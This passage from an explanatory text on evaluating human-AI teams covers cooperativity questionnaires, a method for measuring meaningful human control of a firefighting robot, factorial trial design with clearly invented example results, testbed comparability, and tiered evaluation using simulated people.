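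| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

The scales clearly detected the poor partner. The smaller difference between the person and the rule-based agent is harder to interpret, because students learned what kind of partner they had before they filled in the questionnaires. Some may have given a person more credit than a machine for the same play.

The statements about people's own contribution worked badly. Students rated themselves about the same with every partner, and their answers to the three statements were not very consistent (Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.42; 0.7 is usually considered acceptable). Everyone has to cooperate in Hanabi, so there may have been little real variation to measure. People may also like to think of themselves as cooperative.

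By contrast, the cooperativity scale was very consistent, with an average alpha of 0.93. The analysis mostly supported treating the answers as measures of a single quality, so the scale produces one score. A single score helps when comparing partners but is less useful for studying trade-offs. If a new design made an agent easier to observe but harder to direct, the two changes could cancel out in the score. Researchers could compare individual statements, but Attig and colleagues validated the scale as a whole.

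The scores also haven't yet been linked to task performance or error rates. They correlate strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74 on average), but people gave both ratings in the same session, which tends to inflate such correlations. So although a high score is good evidence that someone found an agent cooperative, it is weak evidence that the agent would be safe to work with.

### Measuring meaningful human control

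A person may have an override button without being able to use it responsibly. Philosophers and engineers use "meaningful human control" for the stronger requirement that people remain in control of a system and morally responsible for what it does. The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, is that someone who designs or uses the system has enough technical and moral understanding for its behaviour to be traced to them.

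Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for a way to measure this. They held a 90-minute online discussion with five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, all of whom had published on the subject. The experts responded to six deliberately provocative statements, one of which was that a cut-off score could determine whether tracing was sufficient. The experts rejected this because they saw control as a matter of degree and wanted designers to aim for the highest score possible.

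The resulting method adapts the cascade approach, which rates tracing on a six-point scale. Verhagen and colleagues suggest how to support each rating with measurements.

| Aspect | Suggested measurement |
|---|---|
| Control exerted by the person and the robot | The division of work, and the person's experience of control |
| The person's involvement | Questions about the situation during pauses |
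| Ability to understand the robot | Questions about the robot's behaviour during pauses |
| Ability to interact with it | How well the person intervenes |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | An interview, and how many outcomes follow firefighting guidelines |

The first score is the higher of the person's and the robot's control. After that, each step keeps the lowest score so far, so a strength in one area cannot make up for a weakness in another. Understanding and interaction share the third step. Verhagen and colleagues compare an overloaded operator, whose running scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an inexperienced one, whose scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but may be easier to help, because only her ability to interact is poor, while the inexperienced operator is weak in understanding, interaction and moral responsibility. The experts therefore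 wanted evaluators to look at all the separate scores.

The method measures intervention using decisions that the robot kept for itself. A hit occurs when the person takes over a morally sensitive decision that the robot wrongly treated as routine, and a miss occurs when she doesn't. A false alarm is an unnecessary takeover.

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

true discovery rate = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

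Suppose the robot keeps 100 decisions, ten of them morally sensitive. A firefighter who takes over eight of those ten and four of the others has a hit rate of 80% and a true discovery rate of 67%. If she took over all 100, her hit rate would be 100% but her true discovery rate only 10%. Two of the experts considered the hit rate important and false alarms much less so. That is reasonable for judging who bears responsibility, but an evaluator looking for trade-offs needs both rates, because a firefighter who takes over everything keeps control by making all the robot's decisions herself.

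The evaluator then interviews people about what they missed. If a firefighter received too many messages, the robot should probably send fewer. If she didn't recognise a moral problem, she may need training. The experts also warned against judging control from one outcome, since people can make a bad decision with full control or get a good result by luck with none.

Verhagen later applied the method in the study where people shared moral decisions with a firefighting robot. Participants took over 27% of the sensitive decisions from the more autonomous robot, which was in effect a low hit rate.

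The method is based on one discussion that one researcher coded, and it was designed for one way of dividing decisions. An evaluator must also choose how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a score on a six-point scale. Because each step keeps only the lowest score, a harsh conversion for one aspect could determine the final result.

### A trial that could detect a trade-off

Many experiments can't show whether two properties conflict, because they vary only one or change both together. In the block-delivery game, for instance, students at the highest level of autonomy lost information and commands at the same time. A factorial trial would pair each version of the display with each version of the controls.

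For the search robot, a basic display might show only its position, while a detailed one would also show the next two rooms it plans to search and any difficulty it has met. Basic controls might only stop the robot, while full controls would let the firefighter change its route and search order. The robot would have the same abilities and failures in all four combinations of display and controls. In some searches, for example, it might misread a room or choose a blocked corridor. The evaluator would measure observability and directability as well as performance, to check whether each change had worked and whether it had affected the other property.

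These invented results show what a trade-off could look like.

| Display | Controls | Correct answers about the robot's state | Commands that worked as intended | Failures corrected within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Detailed | Basic | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Basic | Full | 45% | 75% | 40% |
| Detailed | Full | 65% | 85% | 75% |

With the detailed display, adding full controls reduces correct answers from 80% to 65%, perhaps because people look at the controls instead of the map. This trade-off between directability and observability doesn't harm the team, which corrects the most failures when it has both the detailed display and full controls.

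The last column also shows an interaction: the benefit of one change depends on the other. The detailed display adds 10 percentage points with basic controls and 35 with full controls, so the interaction is 35 − 10, or 25 points. People gain little from seeing a failure they can't correct. A negative interaction would mean that each improvement helped less when combined with the other.

The evaluator could find out whether the loss of observability is unavoidable by testing a fifth version that puts the full controls on the map itself, as IHMC did with the virtual hose. If correct answers returned to 80%, the layout would have caused the loss, not the extra control.

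If each participant used only one version, such a trial would need about 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a display effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 512, because an interaction is the difference between two effects, each measured in only half the participants. Letting everyone try all four versions would reduce the number, but people learn from each failure and are less surprised by the next, so the evaluator would have to vary the order and analyse everyone's first failure separately.

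A small trial can find no significant loss of observability even when there is one, so the evaluator should decide in advance how large a loss would matter. For a robot leading people into a burning building, a loss of five percentage points might be too large.

### Students, testbeds and the word "team"

Trials of this size and design are rare. Much of the evidence comes from students or people recruited online who work with an unfamiliar agent for an hour or less. Such studies can show that a display is confusing, but not what happens after a year of use, when a firefighter knows how the robot usually behaves and may have stopped checking it. The studies by Attig and colleagues also involved only short interactions, although their second scale is meant for partnerships that develop over time.

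Studies are also hard to compare. Researchers usually test teams in a testbed, a simulated task built for experiments. According to a review that Verhagen and colleagues cite, most testbeds have appeared in only one or two studies, and they range from flat grids to virtual reality. One study of how robots can repair trust used a shooting game, while a related study of interdependence used a search task. If their results differ, the cause could be the robot's behaviour or the task.

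Verhagen and colleagues recommend shared, modular testbeds in which researchers can change one component and keep the rest. One warehouse simulation already lets researchers set the robot's reliability to 100% or 70%, change its appearance and choose how it responds to losing someone's trust. But a shared testbed can lead a whole field to study the peculiarities of one game. Overcooked is widely used, yet researchers relied for years on its reward as a sign of cooperation.

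Even the word "team" covers different things. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full to see what kind of evidence each contained. Of the 74 that had looked like core studies of human-AI teams, 36 turned out not to be. Some were reviews or theory, and others did not describe the arrangement of people clearly enough. Four papers that had not looked like core studies turned out to be.

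In 27 of the 86 papers, the "team" was one person and an AI, while 23 involved several people working as peers. Of the 27 one-person studies, 14 still used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes. One study had endoscopists review videos with AI support, while another had four-person intensive-care teams work with an AI agent. Both are useful, but only the second can show whether AI changes how clinicians speak up or share knowledge with each other.

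Only 20 papers specified who could see the AI's output, which is a serious gap for studying observability. If a firefighter can see the robot's route but her commander can't, the robot is observable to only one of them.

Shi and colleagues chose papers to cover varied arrangements, so these counts don't show how common each problem is in the field. Classifying the papers also required judgement. Before the final decisions, one pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in only 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in only 7 of 15. Titles and abstracts could not replace the full text. When four runs of two language models using titles and abstracts all agreed on the arrangement, their label differed from the final one in 34% of cases. The models' task was harder because abstracts were available for fewer than half the papers.

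### Three tiers of evaluation

Testing every version of an agent with hundreds of people would be too slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing, in which people take part when an agent is close to deployment or when researchers need a baseline for a new kind of work.

| Tier | What evaluators test | Possible use for the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone benchmarks | The machine alone | Does it detect people in smoke? |
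| Surrogates | The machine with simulated people | Which of 50 reporting schedules overloads an operator? |
| Real participants | The machine with people | Do firefighters notice and correct its mistakes? |

The proposal is to measure three things in teams: the quality and efficiency of the work, the effects on people (including learning, workload, appropriate trust and a sense of control), and how smoothly the partners communicate and recover from misunderstandings. It is based on argument, not an experiment. Most benchmarks reward AI that can replace people, and the proposal aims to reward AI that makes them more capable instead.

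The second tier is the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated people based on language models probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, biases and the variety of real users. They recommend using the simulations only for early screening.

The cooking-game study gives an idea of how much this could matter. Biswas and colleagues paired the same four agents both with people and with models trained to imitate human players. These are the average rewards in the kitchen where cooperation was optional.

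| Agent | With simulated people | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 |

HSP ranked first with simulated people but third with real ones, while COLE rose from joint last to first. With only 31 participants, some of the change in order may be chance. But a developer relying on the simulation would have chosen HSP, and the people who played with HSP earned little more than half as much as those who played with COLE.
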